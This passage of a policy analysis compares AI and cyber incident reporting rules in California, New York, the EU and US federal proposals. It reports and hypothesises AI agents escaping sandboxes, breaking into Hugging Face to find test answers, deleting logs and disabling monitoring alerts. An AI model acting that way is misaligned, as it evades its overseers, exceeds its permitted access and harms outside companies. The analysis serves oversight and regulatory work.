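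Companies can comply with the AI Act without signing the Code if they show that they meet the Act's requirements another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025. The Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### The three duties side by side

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
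|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of such models, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Events | Weight theft or tampering causing death or injury; loss of control causing death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer | The same four | Death or serious harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
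| Must harm have happened? | Yes, except for deception | Yes, except for deception | Yes under the Act; unclear for breaches listed in the Code |
| Trigger | Discovery of the incident | Determination that an incident has occurred | Awareness or reasonable suspicion that the model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code |
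| Recipient | Cal OES; for imminent risks, the police or another appropriate authority | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for large developers only | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
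| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. But the EU fine is for breaking the Act, and the Code is not law, so if a company reported on day 8 when the Code allowed five days, the Commission would still have to argue that the delay was "undue".

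The reporting triggers conflict more than the deadlines do. Suppose that in 2027 a developer loses control of a model, and someone is seriously injured on 1 March. On 3 March the developer learns from news reports that its model was reasonably likely to have been involved. Its logs confirm the model's involvement on 10 March, and an internal committee formally decides on 20 March that the event was a critical safety incident. The danger has passed, so the 24-hour rules do not apply.

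Under the Code, the developer's 15 days run from its suspicion on 3 March, so the EU report is due on 18 March. California's report is due on 25 March if "discovering" an incident means confirming it, or on 18 March under a stricter reading. New York's 72 hours are the shortest of the three periods, but they end on 23 March, five days after the EU deadline. If the committee had met on 10 March, New York's report would have been due on 13 March, before either of the others, so a developer that investigates promptly has less time to report. A few of the federal cyber rules that the council reviewed have the same defect.

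### Stolen weights and no injury

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a developer discovers that intruders have copied the weights of its best model. Nobody has yet used the stolen copy to hurt anyone.

The developer does not have to report the theft to California, because theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The 24-hour rule for imminent risks doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. The catastrophic-risk category covers only harm that has already happened. The same is true under New York's law. Both states could therefore learn of the theft of a dangerous model only after someone had used it to injure people, unless the developer chose to tell them.

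If the thieves did injure someone in May, the duty would begin, but neither text makes clear when. The developer "discovered" the theft in February, but the theft became a critical safety incident only when someone was injured. The more sensible reading is that California's 15 days start when the developer learns that the theft led to the injury. The developer might not learn this for a long time, because the thieves would be running the model on their own computers and the developer would have no logs of what it did.

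In the EU, a developer that signed the Code would have to send the AI Office a first report by 6 February, because the five-day deadline expressly covers theft of weights. The Act itself may not cover the theft, because it defines a serious incident as one that causes actual harm, and a copied file may not amount to any of the harms it lists. A developer that had not signed the Code could therefore argue that it had no duty to report until the theft led to such harm. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident being "resolved". It is hard to say when that happens, because a company can fix the security gap the thieves used but can't get the weights back.

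### A model outside its developer's control

In the second case, a developer's own coding agent is doing routine internal work when it deletes the logs that would reveal its activity, reaches the internet, and copies files from another company's servers. No intruder is involved, nobody is injured, and the damage is modest. The developer discovers all this on 1 February 2027.

The loss-of-control category in the two state laws does not apply, because it also requires death or bodily injury. Only the deception category might apply, since the agent was doing ordinary work rather than taking part in an evaluation, and deleting logs looks like a deceptive way to defeat monitoring. That category also requires the episode to show a "materially increased" risk of a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which is hard to judge. Engineers could disagree about whether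 this was a minor theft of files or a sign that the model has learned to hide from its developer. If the developer takes the more serious view, it must report to Cal OES by 16 February and to New York within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion. If it decides the risk has not materially increased, it does not have to report to either state, and the states would have little chance of reviewing that decision.

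In the EU, the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, so a signatory would probably have to report by 6 February, though it could dispute whether copying a few files was "serious". The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market. If customers in Europe already use the same model, the duty clearly applies. If the agent runs on an unreleased model, the developer could argue that the Act does not apply. However, a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, exempts some models used purely for internal processes while stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

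Small changes to the facts would change these answers. If the agent had broken into the other company but left its own logs alone, probably only the EU report would be due. If it had deleted the logs without leaving the developer's network, the state reports might be due, but the EU report probably would not be.

### The hack of Hugging Face

Something close to the second case happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI said the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes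 after the Hugging Face hack*). Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to the public broadcaster KQED, and found that the models had accessed five customer datasets.

According to the photo caption in Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state believes the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, examined whether the California, New York and Illinois laws covered the hack and found the answer "far from clear".

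The state's reading is defensible. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, which rules out the loss-of-control category. The remaining category is deception, and breaking out through a security hole does not obviously deceive the developer. The exclusion for evaluations may not apply, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the behavior in question, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not escape.

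The case also shows a weakness in any reporting deadline that runs from when the developer learns of an incident. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI said it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed the incident. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, and OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July. If the deadlines had run from 16 July, a five-day EU deadline would have ended on 21 July and a 15-day California deadline on 31 July. But neither could have started running while OpenAI did not know what its models were doing. The SolarWinds attack exposed the same limit in cyber reporting.

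OpenAI has since proposed a partial remedy. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or evaluation. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might also hold back competitors that can't afford such controls. Even if it does, the proposal addresses a real gap, because California's 15-day reporting deadline is of little use if nobody is monitoring the model for incidents.

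### The duties in operation

There is little evidence yet on how well these duties work. SB 53 requires Cal OES to publish an anonymized, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027. The European Commission issued a reporting template for serious incidents in November 2025, but it gained the power to fine companies for not reporting only four months ago. New York's reporting duty has not begun.

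More is known about incidents that became public in other ways. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. The alleged figures don't show that OpenAI broke SB 53, because an escape during testing that injures nobody usually falls outside the law's definition. But if the figures are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of the incidents, and the state learned the full number by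 investigating.

The suit relies on California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. Neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a claim that OpenAI missed a report due under SB 53. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with court orders and the surrender of profits. California is using older, more general laws for events that SB 53 does not cover.

One episode in Boone's account fits SB 53's deception category better than the Hugging Face hack does. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The internal deployment makes the exclusion for evaluations harder to invoke. Whether the episode was a critical safety incident would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much the episode raised the risk of catastrophe. The short public description does not give enough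 detail to determine either.

On 18 November, California released recommendations to expand incident reporting, as part of a package that includes power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) justifies the package by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. A week before the recommendations, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, had also concluded that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. The state's recommendations are still proposals, and SB 53's definition stays as it is until the legislature amends it.

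### How serious the overlap is

Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026). LawAI says the Illinois law, SB 315, defines a critical safety incident exactly as the other two do.

This problem is small compared with the one in cyber reporting. There are few duties, and the three states share a common definition, which the cyber council could only recommend. They also ask for much the same information. The items that New York's Act requires, as the insurance publisher IRMI lists them, match California's four. A developer could send California and New York nearly the same page of text, and would need to write a separate, much longer report only for the AI Office. Few companies train models at this scale, and those that do can afford lawyers to handle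 the reporting.

An AI incident can also trigger older reporting duties that are not specific to AI. HSF Kramer's lawyers conclude that European data protection law applies to a breach whether or not a human attacker caused it. If a rogue agent copies personal data, the company that held the data may therefore have to notify a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. A listed company may also have to tell its investors. In the second worked example, the company whose files the agent copied could have to file more reports than the agent's developer.

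The states' shared definition is also fragile. New York and Illinois took it from California, which is now considering a wider duty. If California amends its law and the others don't, the definitions will diverge after little more than a year, and developers will have to test each incident against two standards. If the others copy the change, the states will still need to coordinate every later revision. California and New York can both accept an equivalent federal standard, but no such federal duty exists yet.

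## Federal proposals for AI incident reporting

No federal statute requires frontier developers to tell the government about AI incidents. Members of Congress put forward at least six frontier AI proposals in 2026, but none has become law. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in July, has the most detailed reporting requirement. It would give developers 72 hours to report incidents to a new official in the Department of Commerce. The July version would also bar states from requiring their own reports, but the bill's Democratic sponsor has since revised it so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. A federal requirement could therefore replace state requirements or add to them, depending on which version Congress takes up.

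### What applies now

Older federal laws still apply to some AI incidents. For example, a publicly traded developer must tell investors about a material cyber incident, whether or not an AI model was involved. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements to address the dangers of AI itself. At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

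On 29 September, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. *What's In A Name?*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the Accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

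None of these dated commitments is a promise to report incidents. The January standards could add one, and it is unclear whether the Accord itself contains a looser one. An auditor might discover an incident that a company had not disclosed, but the auditor would be working for the company.

### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. LawAI compares the draft's incident reporting duty to those of California and New York. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have run the reporting system and received $100 million a year for all its work.

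Developers would have had 15 days to report, the same as in California, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, which has been preparing comments for the sponsors. The reportable events differed from California's. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the draft did not require anyone to have suffered harm, but that it left out models that deceive their developers. The draft also covered only companies with more than $50 million in gross revenue, so a company below that threshold could have raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model without having to report any incidents.

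For three years, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

### The FRONTIER Act

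On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier AI part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), any company that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
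- loss of control of a frontier model;
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The list resembles California's, but weight theft and loss of control must be reported even if nobody is hurt. This changes what the developers in both earlier examples would have to report. The developer that discovers on 1 February 2027 that intruders have copied its model's weights would have to report the theft by 4 February, whereas California and New York would not require a report until the theft led to an injury. The developer whose coding agent copied another company's files would probably face the same deadline, if that episode counts as a loss of control.

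The bill does not define loss of control. In its commentary, the Canary Institute interprets the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and it wants the sponsors to write that interpretation into the bill. Under this interpretation, the Hugging Face hack was reportable. If OpenAI first had grounds to suspect its models when Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 19 July, two days before the company announced anything publicly. Most of the 80-odd incidents alleged in California's lawsuit would probably count too. That would be a lot of reports from one company, but a federal office could manage them.

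The deadline is 72 hours after the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Unlike in New York, an internal committee could not postpone the deadline by waiting to reach a formal conclusion. In the earlier example of a model that injures someone on 1 March, the federal report would be due by 13 March at the latest, ten days before New York's. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

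Reports would go to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. They need only include the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and anything the Under Secretary adds by regulation. Developers could amend their reports, and members of the public could also submit reports. As in California, large developers would also send regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use.

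The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer and restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. Starting in 2028, Congress and the president would receive an annual report with anonymized totals. The bill exempts outside safety assessors' reports from public-records requests, but it has no matching exemption for incident reports, so developers would have to rely on general exceptions such as the one for trade secrets.

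A developer that missed the deadline could owe up to $1 million, and each further day would count as another violation. A developer that reported ten days late could therefore owe about $10 million. Unlike the state penalties, the federal penalty would apply to every frontier developer.

Unlike CIRCIA, the FRONTIER Act does not stop regulators from basing an action on a company's own report. A candid incident report could therefore give the Under Secretary grounds to order an extra safety assessment of a "very large" developer, one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It could also give the Secretary of Commerce grounds to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

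*Congress moves at tech pace* objects that Commerce would have no power to investigate, since the bill provides for no subpoenas or document demands. This is fair for most developers. For the very large ones, which the commentary puts at roughly five companies, the objection overlooks the outside assessors, who could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The Under Secretary could then ask for the assessors' full findings. The commentary makes a stronger point when it notes that the bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections and provides no money for the new office.

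### A bill only about reporting

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, took a narrower approach. He introduced his bill on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). His bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. PYMNTS describes the subject of the reports as models' dangerous capabilities, so a developer might have to report a capability before any incident occurs.

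Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*, a short news item, gives the deadline as seven days and also lists security breaches and safety incidents as reportable. Commerce would then have 48 hours to alert Congress to the most serious cases. The item says no penalties had been specified.

Under the bill, developers would file an initial report and supplement it as they learned more, according to a press release from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office. The Commerce Department could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and the bill includes protections for sensitive and classified information.

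### The Senate draft and the bills that keep state laws

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill. Stan (2026) relays a Reuters account of its terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have a duty of care that would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the bill would override state AI laws. The reported terms did not include an incident-reporting duty, but the negotiators had not published a text, so the bill could still include one.

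By early December the discussion had moved toward bills that leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which relies on independent verifiers and has no binding federal safety standards;
- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies;
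- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model.

SAFE, MONITOR and the new FRONTIER Act would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare the three on testing, approval and liability but do not mention incident reporting, so it is unclear whether SAFE and MONITOR contain a reporting duty, or whether the new FRONTIER Act keeps July's version of that duty unchanged.

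| Proposal | Recipient | Reportable events | Deadline | State reporting duties | Protections | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | CAISI | Critical safety incidents; no harm needed, deception left out | 15 days | Displaced for three years | Whistleblower rights | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches, safety incidents | Seven days, according to Collab365 | Unclear | For sensitive and classified information | Introduced in June |
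| FRONTIER Act (July) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; police for imminent risks | Weight theft or tampering, catastrophic harm, loss of control, deception | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risks | Barred | Confidential channel, need-to-know access | Introduced in July, since revised |
| Senate draft (September) | No incident duty reported | None reported | None reported | State AI laws overridden | None reported | No text as of mid-September |
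| Revised FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR Acts | New Commerce regulator for testing; unclear for incidents | Unclear | Unclear | Stronger state laws survive | Unclear | Proposed; none has passed |

### A single channel or one more recipient

Only the July FRONTIER Act and the June draft came close to creating a single reporting channel. Suppose all three state laws are in force and a developer loses control of a model in an incident that every law covers. Under current law, it would report to California, New York, Illinois and the EU's AI Office. Under the July bill, it would report to the Under Secretary and the AI Office, and the states could get copies from the federal government. If the revised bill keeps the federal duty and all three states keep theirs, the developer would have to report to five recipients. Moran's bill would have the same effect unless it displaces state law.

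Even the July version would leave some duplicate reporting. The bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, such as data breach laws, and it has no procedure for recognizing a report made to another federal agency. However, once CIRCIA's requirement to forward cyber reports to CISA takes effect, Commerce would probably have to pass on a report that hackers had stolen a model's weights.

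The July bill would also bar states from requiring some reports that the federal government would not require. States could not make developers report a "material failure of a safety mitigation", but such a failure is a federal critical safety incident only if it fits one of the four categories. A developer that found its safeguard against bioweapons requests had stopped working might not have to tell the federal government or any state if nobody had exploited the failure.

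The ban applies to state laws that impose "new" obligations. A state might argue that its existing law is not new, but the sponsors meant the ban to cover existing laws too. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause is aimed at.

### What the bills take from CIRCIA

The July FRONTIER Act does not cite CIRCIA or mention CISA, but its deadline and trigger are nearly identical to CIRCIA's. Reports are due within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The drafters may have taken these terms from New York, since the original RAISE Act had the same deadline and a very similar trigger. Moran's initial and supplemental reports also resemble CIRCIA's. The June draft would have extended a different cyber reporting law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing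 Act, through fiscal 2035. That law protects companies that voluntarily share information about threats.

The bigger difference is that CIRCIA's reporting duties cannot start until CISA finishes its rule, whereas the FRONTIER Act puts the definition in the statute and gives Commerce 180 days to open a reporting channel. Regulations on the format and contents of reports are optional under the Act, so a slow rulemaking would not delay the duty to report.

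In comments on a plan for mandatory CAISI testing, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) likened the problem with the phrase "critical safety incident" to the trouble with CIRCIA, which after four years still had no settled definition of what companies must report. It warned that nothing is enforceable without precise terms. The July bill only partly meets this objection, because a developer and the Under Secretary could still disagree about what "loss of control" means.

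### What supporters and critics say

The sponsors' main argument is that developers should have one national standard, and a supporter quoted in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte praises the bill for giving the largest developers "a single, clear national standard". In the same statement, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, says the bill targets only a handful of companies and spares startups. His description fits the audit requirements better than the duty to report incidents, which has no revenue threshold. The hack of Hugging Face also prompted requests for a stronger bill. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models.

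Most of the criticism has been about preemption. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Brad Carson, president of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preempting the states a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it did not justify taking away states' power to pass their own safeguards.

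Narrowing the preemption in July won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, began supporting the bill once it exempted state laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more favorable than Carson had been in June. Another supporter, quoted in a statement archived by Capitol Releases, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The July text does not ensure this, because its ban on state duties has no delayed start, while Commerce would have up to 180 days to begin accepting reports.

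None of these groups objected to reporting incidents to the federal government. Developers have said less about the bills' reporting terms. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for standards to keep people in control of AI, but this does not commit the company to any particular reporting duty. California's November proposal to expand its own reporting suggests the state does not intend to wait for a federal standard.

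### Prospects

Subramanyam had hoped a committee would consider the FRONTIER Act in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. In the Senate, Cruz had canceled a committee session on his own bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

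The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires then. Democrats will then take control, which favors versions that leave stronger state laws in place, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trahan has said she is still talking with Obernolte, who has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and most of its provisions would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

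## Who must report, what counts and when the deadline starts

CISA expects its proposed rule to cover about 316,000 organizations and to bring in about 26,000 reports a year. A federal AI rule would cover only the few companies that train the most capable models. Much of the cyber debate has been about who must report and how many reports CISA can handle. Those questions are fairly easy for AI, but deciding which events a developer must report is hard, because if the definition leaves out one kind of event, no company in the industry would have to report it.

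The April 2024 proposal remains the best guide to the rule because the White House was still reviewing the final version in November 2026. CISA sent it there on 1 October, according to Paubox. Days earlier, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) described key details as uncertain. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, presented the White House review as the last chance to ask for changes.

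### Covered entities

A covered entity must be "in" one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The presidential directive that names the sectors does not define what belongs to each, so CISA relied on plans that government and industry had written together. Those plans describe the sectors broadly, so the requirement excludes fewer organizations than one might expect. The food and agriculture sector, according to its plan, includes more than 935,000 restaurants and other food service establishments and about 2.1 million farms. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover only critical infrastructure itself. CISA replied that Congress could easily have written that but had chosen broader words.

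From this pool the proposed rule selects organizations by size and by activity, and meeting either test is enough. The size test covers any organization in a sector that exceeds the Small Business Administration's limit for its industry. The sector tests cover organizations that do certain things, even if they are small. They include:

- hospitals with at least 100 beds, and all critical access hospitals, which are mostly small and rural;
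- water systems that serve more than 3,300 people;
- police, fire and ambulance services for populations of 50,000 or more;
- banks, credit unions and commercial nuclear reactors;
- companies that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government.

A large restaurant chain would have to report because of its size, since no sector test covers food. A rural telephone company of any size would have to report.

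Most covered entities appear to be covered through the sector tests. CISA's small-business analysis classifies 310,855 of the 316,244 covered entities, about 98 percent, as small, and a business below the size limit can be covered only through a sector test. The percentage is only a rough guide because the analysis also counts many nonprofits and local governments as small.

### How the cost changes with scope

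CISA estimates that the rule would cost $2.6 billion from 2023 to 2033, $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the federal government. Covered entities would file 210,525 reports in that period. CISA assumed that reporting would begin in 2026, so this is about 72 reports a day over eight years. The average covered entity would file a report about once every 12 years.

CISA also priced four alternatives:

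| Version of the rule | Cost over 11 years (millions) | Change from the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| As proposed | $2,619.8 | |
| Organizations keep incident records for a shorter time | $2,418.3 | 8 percent less |
| No size test | $2,335.1 | 11 percent less |
| Shorter record-keeping and no size test | $2,190.8 | 16 percent less |
| Every organization in the 16 sectors | $45,971.1 | 17.5 times as much |

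Dropping the size test would save little, and CISA thinks the real saving would be even smaller because it would probably need new sector tests for at least five sectors or subsectors, including food, commercial facilities, and oil and gas. CISA also argues that large organizations suffer a disproportionate share of attacks and are better able to report an incident while responding to it.

Covering everyone would bring in 13,180,483 organizations and 5,292,818 reports. The estimate of the government's cost is largely a guess, because CISA simply assumed that its own spending would rise tenfold. About three-quarters of industry's $34.5 billion cost would pay for organizations to read and understand the rule, and only about 9 percent would pay for writing and filing reports. A broad rule is expensive mainly because millions of organizations have to find out what it requires, and most will never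 have anything to report.

An AI rule that uses training compute to decide which developers must report avoids nearly all of this expense. Few companies use close to 10^26 operations in training, and those that do can tell from their computing bills.

### Four kinds of impact

Covered entities would have to report any "substantial" cyber incident, which CISA defines as one that leads to at least one of four impacts:

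- A substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three things that information security protects. Examples include ransomware that encrypts a core business system, a large theft of data, and an outsider's continuing access to a network.
- A serious impact on the safety and resiliency of operations, such as an attack that stops a telephone company from delivering 911 calls.
- A disruption of the organization's ability to do business or to deliver goods or services. A critical access hospital that can't operate because ransomware has hit its medical-records supplier would have to report, even though nobody attacked the hospital directly.
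- Unauthorized access that comes through a cloud provider, another outside service company or a compromised product in the supply chain.

The first three impacts must reach a minimum severity, but CISA doesn't define it in numbers. An extended outage counts, but a few minutes of downtime on a public website usually doesn't. Organizations must use reasonable judgment for cases in between. The FCC's outage rule, by contrast, sets minimums for an outage's duration and size.

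The fourth impact has no minimum severity. If intruders get in through a supplier, the victim must report the incident even if nothing was taken. CISA bases this on SolarWinds, where an intrusion that looked minor at one company was part of a campaign against thousands, and only a count of the minor intrusions would show how far the campaign had spread.

An incident that has any of the first three impacts counts whatever method the attackers used. Congress had told CISA to consider how sophisticated or novel the tactics were, but CISA decided that neither should matter. A new warning about an old technique is useful if the technique still works, and a victim may not know for some time whether a technique is new. CISA also declined to list reportable techniques, because a list of known attacks would leave out new ones.

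The rule does not cover near misses. The usual federal definition of an incident includes imminent threats, but Congress removed them from CIRCIA's definition. An organization would not have to report a blocked phishing message, a failed login attempt, or malware that its antivirus software quarantined. For the same reason, CISA left out the part of the council's model definition about incidents still under investigation.

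An impact can count even if no one is injured. CISA's examples include an attack that significantly increases the chance of a hazardous chemical release, even if nothing leaks. A large theft of data counts even if the thief hasn't used the data yet. Under CIRCIA, damage to a computer system or to the safety of what it controls can trigger a report, while the California and New York AI laws mostly require one only after someone is hurt.

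The rule also excludes lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant, and threats of disruption that the attacker never carries out. A third exclusion covers good-faith work requested by a system's owner or operator, such as a penetration test, in which security specialists try to break in to find weaknesses. Nobody has to report such a test even if it accidentally takes the system down.

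### The deadlines in practice

CISA accepts that an organization may need some limited preliminary analysis to form the reasonable belief that starts the 72 hours, but the organization does not need to know the cause. Suppose a utility's control system fails badly on Monday morning and its engineers can't tell whether a faulty update or an intruder caused it. If at 3 p.m. they first reasonably believe it may have been an intruder, the report is due by 3 p.m. on Thursday. If they are certain it was the update, they have nothing to report. CISA thinks letting companies wait for confirmation would greatly weaken its ability to warn others.

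The 24-hour deadline for reporting a ransom payment applies even if the attack was too minor to count as a covered incident or if someone else pays on the victim's behalf. A company that pays within 72 hours of recognizing a covered incident may combine the incident and payment reports. The hospital chain that recognized its attack at 9 a.m. on Monday and paid at noon on Wednesday could send CISA one joint report by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

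The first report covers the affected systems and their locations, the relevant dates, the vulnerabilities exploited, the defenses in place, the attackers' methods and the company's response, along with a sample of any malware. A company only has to provide what is available and applicable. It must "promptly" send a supplemental report when it learns something substantially new or different, including anything missing from the first report. If it pays a ransom after filing, it has 24 hours to report the payment. The duty to update ends when the company tells CISA that the incident is over and that it has fully mitigated and resolved it.

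*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that participants at CISA's June 2026 town halls objected to both the 72-hour limit and the amount of information due within it. Some worried about CISA holding a central store of companies' network designs and unrepaired weaknesses. CISA pointed to supplemental reports as the answer to the time pressure and invited suggestions for reducing the required information. Fein, Skeath and Leslie, who are lawyers at Covington & Burling, expect CISA to keep the emphasis on speed but think it may ask for less information.

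### Too many reports or too few

Industry has warned about excessive reporting since 2022, before CISA published its proposal. Wiley Rein's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists too many low-impact reports among commenters' main concerns. According to Fein and colleagues, several town hall participants repeated this concern, and many asked CISA to drop the size test.

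CISA argues that it needs many reports because patterns only show up in large amounts of data. One report of an odd login may be a local nuisance, but forty similar reports from different sectors suggest a campaign. CISA quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who told senators after SolarWinds that "the more dots you have", the more likely you are to see a pattern. Still, CISA does not want every report it could legally demand, and it rejected universal coverage because the extra benefit would not match the cost.

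CISA has some evidence that its warnings work. It cites research by the security company Bitsight, which found that organizations were nearly five times as likely to fix a vulnerability quickly if CISA had issued an alert about it. But CISA wrote those alerts without CIRCIA reports, so the finding is little help in estimating how many reports CISA needs to write good alerts.

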